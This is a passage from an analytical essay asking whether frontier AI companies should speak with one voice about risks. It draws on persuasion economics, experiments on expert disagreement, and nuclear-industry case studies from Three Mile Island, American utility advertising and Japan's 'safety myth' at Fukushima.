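The same thing happens in the example of the four companies. For the listener who puts the chance of a script at 50%, belief peaks at 26.2% after three warnings and falls to 25.6% after the fourth. Ten unanimous companies would leave it at 22%, hardly above the starting point. With only a handful of frontier AI companies, the fall is too small to matter. The peak matters more, because adding signatures to a joint statement can't raise belief above it while the listener still suspects a script.

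This result holds only if the fault makes the test completely insensitive to where a pot came from. Gunn and colleagues point out that if adulterated pots from Britain still tested positive slightly more often than adulterated pots from Italy, enough tests would eventually show where the pots came from. Similarly, a common message that favours the industry but still responds somewhat to the facts keeps some value as evidence.

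### When rivalry brings out the truth

Companies choose what to publish, but so far we have treated them as sources with fixed error rates. Economists have studied when competition between self-interested speakers makes them reveal more.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers speakers who can leave things out but can't get away with lying, because listeners can verify what they say. A listener who is well informed and suspicious enough may then not need competing speakers to learn the truth. For example, a regulator might know that a company has run a safety test and treat a missing result as the worst possible one. A company with a good result will publish it, and so will a company with a middling result, to avoid being taken for a bad one. The same reasoning applies to each lower result, until only a company with the worst one gains nothing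 by publishing.

This fails when the listener doesn't know which tests exist. A rival can then help by publishing what the company left out, but only if the rival gains from doing so. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between speakers can replace the listener's own knowledge and scepticism when the speakers' interests are opposed enough. When their interests are less opposed, the listener may need to be sceptical as well as hear from competing speakers.

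In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan studied advice that the listener cannot verify. A decision maker consults two experts, one after the other, each of whom wants to push the decision in a particular direction. Consulting the second expert never helps if both want to push it the same way, but always helps if they want to push it in opposite directions. In that case, a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal may bring out everything the experts know.

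By this reasoning, the number of AI companies speaking matters less than where their interests diverge. Amodei and Huang disagree about jobs, but both profit if employers believe AI can do a lot of work. Another AI company's opinion on how much work AI can do therefore adds little, and a trade union's or an insurer's would probably add more. Disagreements between AI companies should be more informative on questions where one company's gain is another's loss, such as whose model is safer.

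Companies also decide what to investigate. In Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, speakers begin with no private knowledge and publicly choose which tests to run. More competition tends to produce more information, provided that every speaker can run any test it likes, including one whose results are correlated with a rival's. AI companies only partly meet this condition, because they can test one another's released models but not the unreleased ones, which outsiders know least about.

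In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) tested a version of this theory in the laboratory. Some participants faced a single sender trying to influence a decision, and others faced two competing senders who took turns revealing information publicly. Together, the two competing senders revealed more than the single sender did.

Rivals may see that competition is forcing them to reveal everything and agree to stop it. *Information agreements* (Aköz and Samsonov, 2025) describes an election with Left, Centrist and Right parties. The voter initially sees an 80% chance that the Centrist party is best and a 10% chance for each of the others. Left and Right each value their own victory at 3, a Centrist victory at 1 and each other's victory at 0. If the parties campaign against one another, the voter learns everything and picks the best party, so Left and Right each have an expected payoff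 of 1.1.

Left and Right do better by jointly promoting a respected expert as referee. The expert endorses Left or Right whenever that party is best. When the Centrist party is best, the expert endorses Left and Right one time in eight each. An endorsement of Left is then 50% likely to be correct, which is just enough for the voter to follow it. Left and Right can now each expect 1.2. The voter, who would otherwise have chosen correctly every time, picks the wrong party in one election in five.

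Aköz and Samsonov call this type of agreement "beneficial censorship", meaning that it benefits the parties who make it. They show that it is impossible when each speaker gains only if the listener chooses that speaker's favoured action, because any concealment would reduce at least one speaker's chances and that speaker wouldn't agree to it. Frontier AI companies are in that position when they compete for a customer. But public hostility or a costly regulation could hurt them all, so in those cases the theory implies that they could gain by withholding information together.

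### What expert disagreement does to an audience

Research on health news has the longest record of studying how real audiences respond to contradictory claims. *Adverse Outcomes Associated With Media Exposure to Contradictory Nutrition Messages* (Nagler, 2014) used an American survey to examine conflicting reports about whether wine, fish, coffee and vitamins are good for people. People who had seen more of these contradictions were more confused about nutrition, and confused people were more likely to think that scientists keep changing their minds. A later British survey of 676 people, *Associations between conflicting nutrition information, nutrition confusion and backlash*, found a similar pattern and linked this backlash to eating less fruit and vegetables.

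Surveys can't show whether distrust or noticing contradictions came first, because someone who already distrusts nutrition scientists may notice their contradictions more. Randomised trials avoid this problem. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) collected 68 of them, with 38,947 participants in all. In one, by Chang, 120 students who read contradictory health findings thought less of the research and were less willing to follow its advice. In a larger trial, Nagler and colleagues showed a representative sample of 1,474 people conflicting information about mammography, which reduced their support for the advice and provoked more negative emotions.

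Gustafson and Rice compared disagreement among experts with other ways of expressing uncertainty. No experiment in their collection found that disagreement improved belief, credibility or willingness to act overall, and many found that it had negative effects. Giving a range or a probability had positive effects or none, while statements that more research was needed had mixed effects. These findings favour giving a common range over disagreeing in public, at least when the range honestly covers what the experts think.

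Newer and more quantitative work has weakened that conclusion. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined results from 43 articles and expressed each effect as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Disagreement made attitudes slightly less favourable, with a *d* of −0.12, but had no clear effect on credibility. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read about disagreement would have the less favourable attitude about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if disagreement had no effect.

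Guo and colleagues also found that numerical uncertainty made attitudes slightly worse (*d* = −0.15), contrary to the earlier review. That estimate rests on only three comparisons. Admitting gaps in knowledge made speakers slightly more credible (*d* = 0.09). These effects are so small that they could hardly explain a collapse of public confidence in AI companies.

The topic and audience may matter more. In their own experiment with 2,247 Americans, *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, Gustafson and Rice (2019) found that uncertainty of any kind usually had no effect. Disagreement occasionally did slight harm when the topic was climate change, but not when it was food labelling or dangerous machinery.

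In two experiments described in Gustafson and Rice's review, Aklin and Urpelainen told 3,331 people that different shares of experts, such as 60%, 80% or 98%, supported an environmental policy. More agreement increased support for the policy among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who didn't. Gustafson and Rice suggest that near-unanimity may have confirmed the distrustful group's suspicion that experts were colluding, though the experiments did not establish why support fell. If the public's dislike of AI extends to its developers, a united message from them could have the same effect.

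Nearly all these trials differ from the AI case in two ways. The experts were scientists, whereas AI executives have products to sell. Gustafson and Rice also included only experiments that presented uncertainty within one message, such as a news article mentioning that some scientists disagree. Watching rival chief executives attack each other for a year could be more confusing or, for people who follow the arguments, more informative.

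### Certainty that later evidence contradicts

A single confident message may look better than a hesitant one until something contradicts it. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* tested this in a trial of about 330 people, who read either a certain or an uncertain announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine and then conflicting information.

Straight after the announcement, people who had read the certain version were no more willing to be vaccinated than the other group (*d* = 0.01). After the conflicting information, their willingness fell further than the other group's, and this difference in decline was statistically significant. The final gap between the groups was small (*d* = 0.20) and could have been due to chance. Trust in government broadly followed the same pattern.

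This suggests that if companies issue a shared reassurance or alarm that leaves out the doubts behind it, contradicting evidence will count against every company that joined in. However, the trial covered minutes rather than years, and a government health announcement starts with more authority than most technology companies have.

### People often fail to discount copied sources

The calculation about the script implies that listeners should give little weight to voices that repeat one another, but Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) found in *The Illusion of Consensus* that people often give such voices full weight.

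In the first experiment, 240 Americans read invented news articles about Japan's economy and then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agreed that the economy would keep improving. One group of 80 read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. Another 80 read the same mix, except that all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. The remaining 80 read one optimistic and one pessimistic article.

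Although the second group's evidence came from only one expert on each side, its readers were 13 points more confident than people who had read one article on each side. They were only 2 points less confident than people who had heard from four optimistic experts, a difference well within chance. Inattention doesn't explain the result, because participants could usually pick out the experts' names from a list afterwards.

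Readers may have assumed that four journalists had each checked the expert's credentials. Yousif and colleagues therefore replaced the articles with student essays on a Swedish tax proposal, since students could not have verified the claims. Repeating one source still raised confidence by 11 points, compared with 12 for separate sources. In another experiment, people had to identify the sources before giving their rating. Repetition then added 11 points and separate sources 14, and one analysis that excluded the most extreme answers suggested that people partly discounted the repetition.

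They also asked people directly, and half said that articles with separate sources were more believable than articles sharing one source. Among that half, articles sharing one source still raised confidence by 14 points, compared with 20 for articles with separate sources. These people may have discounted the shared source a little, but the gap is too small to be reliable in a group of that size.

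The exception was a set of articles about a bear on a school campus. Four accounts that all relied on one student added about 4 points, while four separate witnesses added 23. People seem to understand that repeating one sighting adds no new evidence. They have more trouble with forecasts and judgements, where each additional writer might have weighed the evidence independently.

Most statements by AI leaders about jobs or catastrophe resemble the forecast for Japan's economy more than the bear example. People would therefore probably be better at discounting copied claims about an incident, such as whether a model got into a government network, than copied claims about the distant future. If companies coordinated a forecast, it might be very persuasive.

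These results suggest that people don't follow the arithmetic, although it still shows what they should believe. Together with Aklin and Urpelainen's findings, the results also suggest that people may overlook obvious copying but react strongly to collusion they already suspect. The articles about Japan gave readers no reason to think that the expert was biased or that the writers had agreed on what to write. A hidden script could therefore persuade many people until someone exposed it, which makes hidden coordination more tempting for companies and more harmful to their listeners. Disclosure may help less than one would hope, because readers who had just named the shared source still gave it most of the weight of four separate sources.

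### Admitting risks

One speaker's statement against interest, meaning one that could harm the speaker, can also be stronger evidence than statements from several speakers. Suppose a company expects to lose sales by warning of a danger, so it warns with probability 0.5 if the danger is real and only 0.05 if it isn't. The company fails to warn of half of all real dangers, but its warning is 10 times as likely if the danger is real, a likelihood ratio of 10. One such warning raises the listener's probability that the danger is real from 20% to 71%, compared with 67% after the three independent warnings in the earlier example.

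*Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, 1978) tested how people respond to a speaker who takes an unexpected position. Participants read a speaker's argument favoring environmental protection over a business interest. Some had learned that the speaker had a business background or was addressing a business audience, so they expected the opposite argument. These participants thought the speaker was less biased, and changed their own opinions more, than participants who had expected an environmental message.

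In that experiment, listeners compared the message with what they expected the speaker to say naturally. By that standard, a company known for warning about AI gains little from another warning, even if the warning costs it money. Huang would probably surprise and persuade more people than Amodei by voicing fears about jobs. Coordination also makes warnings less convincing, because companies that agree to warn at the same time avoid most of the cost that makes a lone warning credible.

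The effect of a two-sided message depends on how the speaker deals with the drawbacks. *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (O'Keefe, 1999) combined more than a hundred comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages. Raising an objection and answering it persuaded people better than ignoring it, while raising it without answering it generally did worse than ignoring it. Both differences were small, with correlations below 0.1. *Two-Sided Advertising* (Eisend, 2006) found that advertisements admitting a drawback tended to make their source more credible.

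A speaker can therefore become more believable without becoming more persuasive. In Johnson and Slovic's three experiments on chemical hazards, which Gustafson and Rice also reviewed, people trusted an agency more when it gave a range for a risk, but thought it less competent. In a German experiment with 945 people, Retzbach and Maier found that describing both the benefits and harms of nanotechnology had no effect on belief or trust. *Caught in the Crossfire*, a study of vaccine messages in the United States and China, cites evidence that presenting both sides of health information can make people ambivalent and reluctant to act.

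An AI company that admits a danger therefore has to say what it will do about it. If the company says only that its model could help someone build a weapon, it raises an objection without answering it. It can answer the objection by explaining how it tests for this danger and what test result would lead it to withhold the model. Regulators, and parents deciding whether to use the product, are better served by a message that leaves them appropriately hesitant, though an advertiser who cared only about sales might prefer to leave the danger out.

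### Experiments with messages about AI

Recent studies of AI messages have mostly varied the message and not the speaker. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared texts that described AI in human terms with texts that did not, and found negligible immediate effects. In a separate condition, texts that focused on AI's risks did shift people's views within a single session. This suggests that AI companies could standardise their vocabulary without changing opinions much, but that agreeing to stress or omit the risks would have larger effects.

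*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard book event, taken before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation about whether advanced AI, developed unimpeded, threatens human existence. Their median estimate of that risk rose from 50% to 70%, and those who knew least beforehand changed their estimates most. Attendees also became more confident in their estimates, even after hearing two sides. But people who choose to attend such a talk are unusual, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the talk.

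Warnings can also lower trust without helping people decide when to trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), participants saw specific explanations of the risks of asking chatbots about health, instead of the usual warning that AI can make mistakes. Their trust fell, but they became no more confident about when to rely on the answers. Some checked the warnings against their own experience and rejected them. One participant assumed the chatbot in the study was worse than the one they paid $20 a month for. Others concluded that AI could not be trusted at all.

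None of these three studies varied who delivered the warning, so they can't show whether people would believe Amodei more than a rival, an academic or a government tester. Researchers could find out by showing everyone the same claims about AI and randomly varying the speaker, how many other companies make each claim, and whether readers learn that the companies agreed on the wording beforehand. If half the claims were true and half false, they could measure both whether an agreed message persuades people and whether it helps them tell true claims from false ones.

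## Nuclear power: conflicting statements at Three Mile Island and a shared assurance in Japan

Experiments show how a few minutes of reading can change an opinion, but not what happens when people depend on a message for days or decades. In 1979, a utility, a federal regulator and a state government contradicted one another for five days about an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In Japan, utilities and ministries told the public for decades that a serious nuclear accident couldn't happen, until three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011.

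### Five days at Three Mile Island

J. Samuel Walker's history *Three Mile Island* calls the accident the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation. It began at about four in the morning on Wednesday, March 28, 1979, on an island in the Susquehanna River near Harrisburg. The pumps supplying water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped, pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The instruments led the operators to think the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and the core overheated.

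About half the core melted, but engineers did not find this out until the mid-1980s, so nobody could have given the public an accurate account in the week of the accident. Three organisations tried: Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant; the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors; and Pennsylvania's government, led by Dick Thornburgh, who had been governor for ten weeks.

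On Wednesday morning, Metropolitan Edison announced that a pump had malfunctioned and the reactor would be out of service for about a week. Its spokesmen said they had recorded no significant radiation outside the plant and expected none. At a press conference shortly before eleven, Lieutenant Governor William Scranton repeated the company's assurances and said everything was under control. A state engineer then told reporters there that monitoring had detected a small amount of radioactive iodine.

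That afternoon Scranton learned that the plant had been venting radioactive steam. John Herbein, the company's vice president for generation, had not mentioned it when he spoke to reporters because, he said, "it didn't come up". The company had lost the state's trust in under twelve hours, and Scranton went back to the press to say that the situation was more complex than the company had first led the state to believe.

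Thursday's statements were calmer but no more reliable. An NRC official told reporters that the danger to people outside the plant was over. That night, NRC staff told the governor's office that the core was in much worse condition than they had thought. The NRC and the state also spent the evening trying to get each other to announce that the plant would release slightly radioactive waste water into the river. The state gave in around midnight, saying it had agreed reluctantly.

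On Friday morning, plant staff vented gas to relieve the pressure in a tank, and a helicopter directly above the plant measured 1,200 millirem of radiation an hour. At NRC headquarters near Washington, a staff member had just calculated that a hypothetical release would expose people on the ground to the same rate. Officials took the helicopter's reading as confirmation of the calculation, although it was taken in the air above a vent rather than at ground level. They advised the state to evacuate people within ten miles of the plant.

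A county emergency director told residents on the radio that they might have to leave. The state's radiation engineers thought an evacuation was unnecessary, but had trouble reaching Governor Thornburgh because the telephone lines were jammed. NRC chairman Joseph Hendrie then told Thornburgh that people didn't need to evacuate, but that those close to the plant should stay indoors. Later that morning, when Thornburgh asked about pregnant women, Hendrie replied that if his wife were pregnant, he would get her out. At 12:30 p.m., Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave.

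Herbein gave reporters a much lower radiation reading than the 1,200 millirem they had already heard about. When they pressed him, he said he didn't know why the company needed to "tell you each and every thing that we do".

Within a few hours, residents had heard that they should prepare to leave, that they should stay inside, and that some of them should go. Thornburgh's advice to leave applied to a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left. The contradictory statements probably account for some of that difference, but fear of radiation would have driven some families away whatever officials said. Hendrie told his fellow commissioners that day that he and the governor were like "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions".

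The last big dispute was about a bubble of hydrogen that had collected at the top of the reactor vessel. Hydrogen explodes only if there is enough oxygen to burn it, and some NRC experts calculated that radiation was steadily producing oxygen by splitting the cooling water. On Saturday morning Herbein said that the bubble had shrunk and that he personally thought the crisis was over. Within hours an NRC official at the plant said it wasn't over. That afternoon Hendrie told reporters in Washington's suburbs that a precautionary evacuation might be necessary while engineers removed the bubble. That evening the Associated Press, citing an unnamed NRC source, reported that the bubble might become explosive within two days.

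The calculation was wrong. The water contained so much dissolved hydrogen that any oxygen that formed would immediately recombine with it, so an explosive mixture couldn't develop. NRC experts settled this among themselves on Sunday, April 1, the day President Jimmy Carter toured the plant to reassure the public.

### One spokesman

Harold Denton, the official who contradicted Herbein on Saturday, ran the NRC's reactor licensing office. On Friday Thornburgh had complained to Carter about the conflicting advice, and Carter agreed to send one expert they could both rely on. Denton arrived that afternoon with about a dozen colleagues. The White House arranged for him to speak about the reactor, Thornburgh about evacuation, and its own staff about federal relief. Metropolitan Edison stopped holding its own briefings after Saturday.

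Denton calmed people, partly because he spoke plainly and admitted what he didn't know. He had made a mistake on Friday morning, when he and other officials misread the helicopter's measurement and recommended an evacuation. But he could now question the plant's engineers in person, and he had no commercial interest in the plant. He also had the authority of the agency that decided whether it could operate.

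The arrangement reduced the number of speakers without settling the disagreement inside the NRC. Denton was already the main spokesman on Saturday night when an NRC source gave the Associated Press its story. He and Thornburgh had to hold a late press conference to say there was no immediate danger. Better coordination might have kept the story out of the news, but it would not have corrected the calculation behind it, which required better chemistry.

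Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny. It reported in October 1979 that the public had been poorly served but found no systematic attempt at a cover-up. Some official sources were confused about the facts. The utility tried to minimise the accident on the first day, despite substantial evidence that it was serious. The NRC was later the source of exaggerated stories and was slow to confirm the good news about the bubble.

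These errors ran in opposite directions, so a compromise between the speakers would have been no more accurate than their conflicting statements. If the utility and the NRC had agreed on a statement on Wednesday morning, it would probably have resembled the utility's announcement about a broken pump, because the utility had most of the information. The state discovered the steam release because it had its own engineers and wasn't bound by a joint statement.

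The Kemeny Commission also saw a drawback in having fewer people speak to reporters. Some people with information were told not to talk to the press, which reduced the confusion but conflicted with the press's tradition of checking facts with several sources. Many of those who did brief reporters lacked the expertise to explain the accident, and the experts often spoke in jargon. Reporters frequently didn't know enough science to follow them, and the commission judged many stories about radiation too garbled to be useful. It recommended that utilities and news organisations prepare before the next accident.

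Denton, whose role is sometimes cited as an argument for speaking with one voice, spoke for the government. American utilities did not meet that weekend to agree on a statement, and one would probably have added little, because the other utilities knew less about the reactor than Metropolitan Edison did and had as much reason to want people to stay calm.

### What the American utilities shared afterwards

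The utilities started working together within months of the accident, on both operations and public relations. In December 1979 they opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta, and every American utility with a nuclear plant joined.

INPO was a response to the failure to pass on a warning from an earlier incident. Eighteen months before the accident, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was running at low power and they noticed the valve in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to warn its other customers about the mistake, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island.

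INPO collects reports of such events and sends the lessons to every plant. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, spend weeks at a plant watching how people work and then grade the plant. Chief executives hear one another's grades, so a bad one embarrasses an executive in front of the peers whose opinion matters most to them. It can also raise the plant's insurance premiums. The utilities accept this because one company's accident can ruin all of them. After Three Mile Island, regulators and the public treated the accident as a problem for the whole industry, not just Metropolitan Edison.

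INPO keeps plants' grades and reports confidential, on the theory that staff will admit more to colleagues than to reporters. Public Citizen, a consumer group, tried to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency withhold them. The court ruled that the government could keep voluntarily supplied information secret if the supplier wouldn't normally publish it. The public therefore can't use INPO's grades to compare plants and has to rely on the NRC, which does its own inspections and publishes the results.

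Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell steeply over the next two decades, which suggests that the sharing worked. But the NRC tightened its rules over the same period, so the decline can't all be credited to INPO. Peer review also didn't catch everything. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a cavity the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had noticed it in time.

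### Advertising nuclear power as clean

The industry's other joint project was to improve its image. Ann Bisconti, who led its opinion research, recalls in *How to Make Advertising about Nuclear Energy Effective* (2021) that faulty communication about the accident persuaded industry leaders to fund a large programme of print and television advertising, and that they created the US Council for Energy Awareness to run it. She arrived in 1983, when the advertising was already under way, and began testing all of it on audiences. The council later became part of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), a trade association whose members included every utility licensed to operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States.

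An advertisement that tests well may still be untrue. In 1998 NEI advertisements in national newspapers and magazines described nuclear power as "environmentally clean" and said it generated electricity without polluting air or water. Environmental and consumer groups complained to the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own watchdog and part of the Better Business Bureau. It upheld their complaint that November.

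According to Public Citizen's *Better Business Bureau* (1998), the watchdog called the claim "environmentally clean" premature at best because the country had no permanent place to put highly radioactive waste. It rejected the water claim because many plants discharge hot water, which harms aquatic life. It accepted that the claim about air might be technically true but found it misleading. A reactor burns nothing, but the plants that enriched uranium for American reactors used a great deal of electricity from coal, which the claim left out.

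NEI knew about the coal, since it stated on its own website that enriching the fuel for one million kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity released about 10 metric tons of carbon. Public Citizen and its allies quoted this in their *Petition to Declare NEI Advertisements False and Misleading*, along with an industry estimate that enrichment caused about 4% of the greenhouse gas emissions of an equivalent coal plant. Counting only enrichment, the industry could therefore have advertised emissions about 96% lower than coal's, which would have been almost as impressive as zero and much easier to defend.

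NEI disputed the watchdog's authority over what it considered political advertising, and pointed out that counting emissions from the whole fuel cycle was novel. The review board rejected NEI's appeal on procedural grounds. When NEI ran another advertisement with a similar claim about air and refused to change it, the watchdog referred the case to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on June 2, 1999. Public Citizen and other groups petitioned the FTC the same day.

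That December, FTC staff wrote to NEI's president that they would not take the case. They found it difficult to decide whether the advertisements were commercial speech, which the FTC can police, or political speech, which the US Constitution protects more strongly. NEI had placed many of the advertisements in publications read by legislators, timed some around votes in Congress, and tested them on people who resembled policy leaders. But many households could already choose their electricity supplier, or soon would, and the claims might influence their choice. The staff thought the same message would probably be commercial speech if a company mailed it to those households.

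They gave their opinion on the claims anyway. They agreed with the watchdog that NEI had not substantiated "environmentally clean" or the claim about water, and took no position on the air and greenhouse gas claims. They added that closing the case did not mean NEI had complied with the law or broken it.

Both sides later simplified the letter for the public. NEI Nuclear Notes (2006), the institute's blog, reported that the FTC had "ruled" that NEI was not engaged in unfair or deceptive advertising, and it left out the criticism. CorpWatch's *Nuclear Energy Industry*, a critical account, reported that the agency had found the advertising inaccurate but had ruled it protected political speech. The letter contains neither ruling, and it leaves the legal question about political speech open.

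NEI's members all benefited from the advertisements, so none had a reason to correct them. The correction came from outsiders with interests of their own. Many of the complainants opposed nuclear power, and one, Green Mountain Energy Resources, sold competing "green" electricity. A rival seller pointed out what the industry had omitted, which is how Milgrom and Roberts expected opposed interests to help a listener. But the complainants waited over a year for an answer, and it was advisory.

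INPO and the advertising campaign had nearly the same members. INPO asked plants to report their faults to people who could recognise them and had inspectors check the reports, whereas in the advertisements the utilities asked the public to accept a conclusion. The utilities' cooperation through INPO was much more useful, even though the advertising was what they showed the public.

### Japan's promise of absolute safety

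Many Japanese people came to believe that the country's nuclear plants were absolutely safe, a belief critics later called the "safety myth". *‘Safety Myth’ Left Japan Ripe for Nuclear Crisis* (Onishi, 2011), a New York Times report, opens with an exhibition based on *Alice in Wonderland* that the operator of the Shika nuclear plant built nearby. In the exhibition, the White Rabbit worries that energy is running out, and a robot Dodo tells Alice about a clean, safe source called nuclear power. As quoted in Truthdig's *Japan’s Nuclear ‘Safety Myth’*, the report also described advertising campaigns through organisations that existed solely to promote nuclear safety, and government-mandated textbooks that presented nuclear power favourably.

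Critics called the groups that maintained this belief the "nuclear village". The groups depended on one another. Utilities needed towns to accept reactors, and the ministry that supervised the safety regulator also promoted nuclear power. Politicians wanted the utilities' contributions, and media companies wanted their advertising. Journalists who criticised the village could lose access to it. On the day of the earthquake, the chairman of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, was in China with members of the Japanese media whom the company was entertaining. These groups could maintain a common message without signing an agreement because each had its own reason not to contradict it.

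Japan's big utilities had little competitive reason to depart from the shared message, because each had a regional monopoly and could not win customers by admitting a fault and promising to run safer reactors than its neighbours. Antinuclear groups and some scientists did dissent, but few of them had access to a plant's internal studies, and officials could treat their warnings as hostility to nuclear power.

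The promise of absolute safety made it awkward for operators to improve their plants. Suppose an operator has told a town that a severe accident can't happen, and its engineers then propose equipment for dealing with one. If the operator installs it, residents will ask why the plant needs it. They may also ask whether the plant should keep running until the equipment is installed, and people suing to close the plant can cite it as an admission that a severe accident is possible. The operator can avoid these problems by not installing the equipment.

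TEPCO later admitted that it had reasoned in much this way. On October 12, 2012, a task force led by its president, Naomi Hirose, published a reform plan that listed why the company hadn't prepared (TEPCO, 2012). TEPCO had completed a set of severe-accident measures in 2002 and then taken no more. It had worried that admitting more were needed would create a risk of litigation, that carrying them out would make the public anxious and strengthen antinuclear movements, and that it might have to shut the plant until they were in place. It had also feared that disclosing its studies of tsunami risk would lead to an immediate shutdown.

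These fears led TEPCO to withhold an important tsunami estimate. The company had earlier used a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to estimate that the highest tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi would be 5.7 metres. The highest on record there was 3.1 metres, so the company's tsunami assessors considered the estimate cautious. In 2008 a trial calculation based on a different earthquake gave a height of 15.7 metres, well above the ground on which the reactors stood. TEPCO asked for more research instead of building defences, and didn't give the regulator the figure until March 7, 2011. Four days later a tsunami of about that height flooded the plant, disabled most of its emergency generators and led to the meltdowns.

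The 5.7-metre estimate shows that even a shared technical method can cause trouble when everybody relies on it. TEPCO found that its managers had trusted the society's authority and that its equipment engineers had accepted the result without checking how cautious the method was. The company also had not acted after a 1999 flood knocked out off-site power at the Le Blayais plant in France. By contrast, Tohoku Electric had decided decades earlier to build its Onagawa plant nearly 15 metres above the sea. The plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi but survived the tsunami without a meltdown.

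The parliament's investigation commission, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, reported in July 2012 that the accident was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. This was regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. The commission found that the utilities had resisted stricter rules through their trade association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies. TEPCO feared that such rules would interfere with its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. In the early 1990s, regulators had asked the utilities to help write the explanation of why plants needn't prepare for a long loss of all power.

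In his preface to the English version, Kurokawa also blamed Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. TEPCO's list suggests a simpler explanation. A company in any country would hesitate to admit a danger if doing so could help its opponents in court and close a profitable plant.

TEPCO's confession is strong evidence because it went against the company's interests at a time when it faced large compensation claims. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Tokyo Electric Power didn't act on safety issues before tsunami* (2012) reported that this was the first time TEPCO had acknowledged that it could have avoided the crisis. But TEPCO also had something to gain from confessing. The government had taken control of the company that summer, and TEPCO wanted to restart its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, so it needed to convince the public that it had changed. The parliamentary commission's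 earlier findings support the confession on the main points.

The wish to keep people calm also affected emergency planning. In 2010, Niigata Prefecture, where an earthquake had damaged the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant three years earlier, wanted to practise for a nuclear accident caused by an earthquake. The national regulator advised that this would cause unnecessary anxiety, so the prefecture held a drill that assumed heavy snow instead.

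Officials continued to reassure the public after the tsunami. On March 12, 2011, a spokesman for the regulator said, correctly, that the core of one reactor might be melting, and the agency soon replaced him. TEPCO avoided the word "meltdown" until May, and a panel it commissioned found in 2016 that its president during the accident had told staff not to use it. At Three Mile Island, officials had given reporters too many versions of events, but nobody could stop the state's engineers from mentioning iodine.

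### Contradiction and agreement compared

Metropolitan Edison's assurance failed on its first day because the state had its own measurements and the NRC had its own staff. People in Pennsylvania heard too many statements, several of them false, but they could at least tell that something was wrong. Japan's assurance lasted for decades because the people best able to disprove it had reasons not to. The public would have been told the plants were safe whether or not they were, so the assurance gave them almost no information.

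The harm from the two accidents was also very different. The releases at Three Mile Island had no detectable effect on public health, and most people who fled returned within weeks. Fukushima displaced more than 150,000 people, some for years. Communication doesn't explain most of that difference, since a valve failed at Three Mile Island and a tsunami destroyed the power supply at Fukushima. But Japan's shared message contributed to the lack of preparation before the accident, whereas the contradictions in Pennsylvania started after the reactor had failed.

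A single spokesman therefore makes most sense during an emergency, when people have to decide within hours whether to leave and the spokesman has access to the facts. It makes much less sense for long-running claims about a technology's safety, because the public has time to follow a debate and a mistake that nobody is free to point out can last for decades.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

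Like the Japanese utilities, an AI company that has told customers its model is safe may hesitate to publish a test result showing danger or to announce a new safeguard, since either could look like an admission that the model was unsafe. If every company had given the same assurance, the first to qualify it would also embarrass the others. But frontier AI companies compete for customers, unlike the Japanese utilities, and several of them already say publicly that their technology is dangerous. An agreed message might just as well exaggerate the risks, and the Japanese case provides little evidence about that.

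The American case depended on a regulator with technical authority. The NRC had licensed the reactor at Three Mile Island, employed people who understood it, and could send them inside without negotiating access. Frontier AI companies need no comparable federal licence to build a model in the United States. When Anthropic's models affected government websites in 2026, the company reviewed the incidents itself before it briefed officials. Outside evaluators embedded at AI companies could provide some independent knowledge, but they would be there by invitation and couldn't order a shutdown. If several AI companies gave conflicting accounts of an emergency, the White House would have trouble finding an official with the knowledge and authority that Denton had.

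Even a strong regulator could not settle everything AI executives argue about. Denton had to describe one damaged reactor, and further measurements and calculations could show whether he was right, but no inspector can measure how many office jobs will exist in 2030 or the probability that people will lose control of a future AI system. A regulator can also join in the reassurance, as Japan's did despite having legal powers and technical staff. To check AI companies' claims, a government would need its own test results, as Pennsylvania had its own radiation readings, and officials who were free to publish them even if the companies objected.

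## Medicines: the opioid makers' shared campaign and the 2020 vaccine pledge

Drug companies compete for customers, which Japan's utilities did not, and a regulator can keep their products off the market. Even so, American opioid makers spent years using medical societies and patient groups that looked independent to spread a reassurance about addiction. In September 2020, nine companies developing COVID-19 vaccines signed a public pledge about how they would test them. Johnson & Johnson took part in both episodes, so differences between good and bad companies can't fully explain why the episodes turned out so differently.

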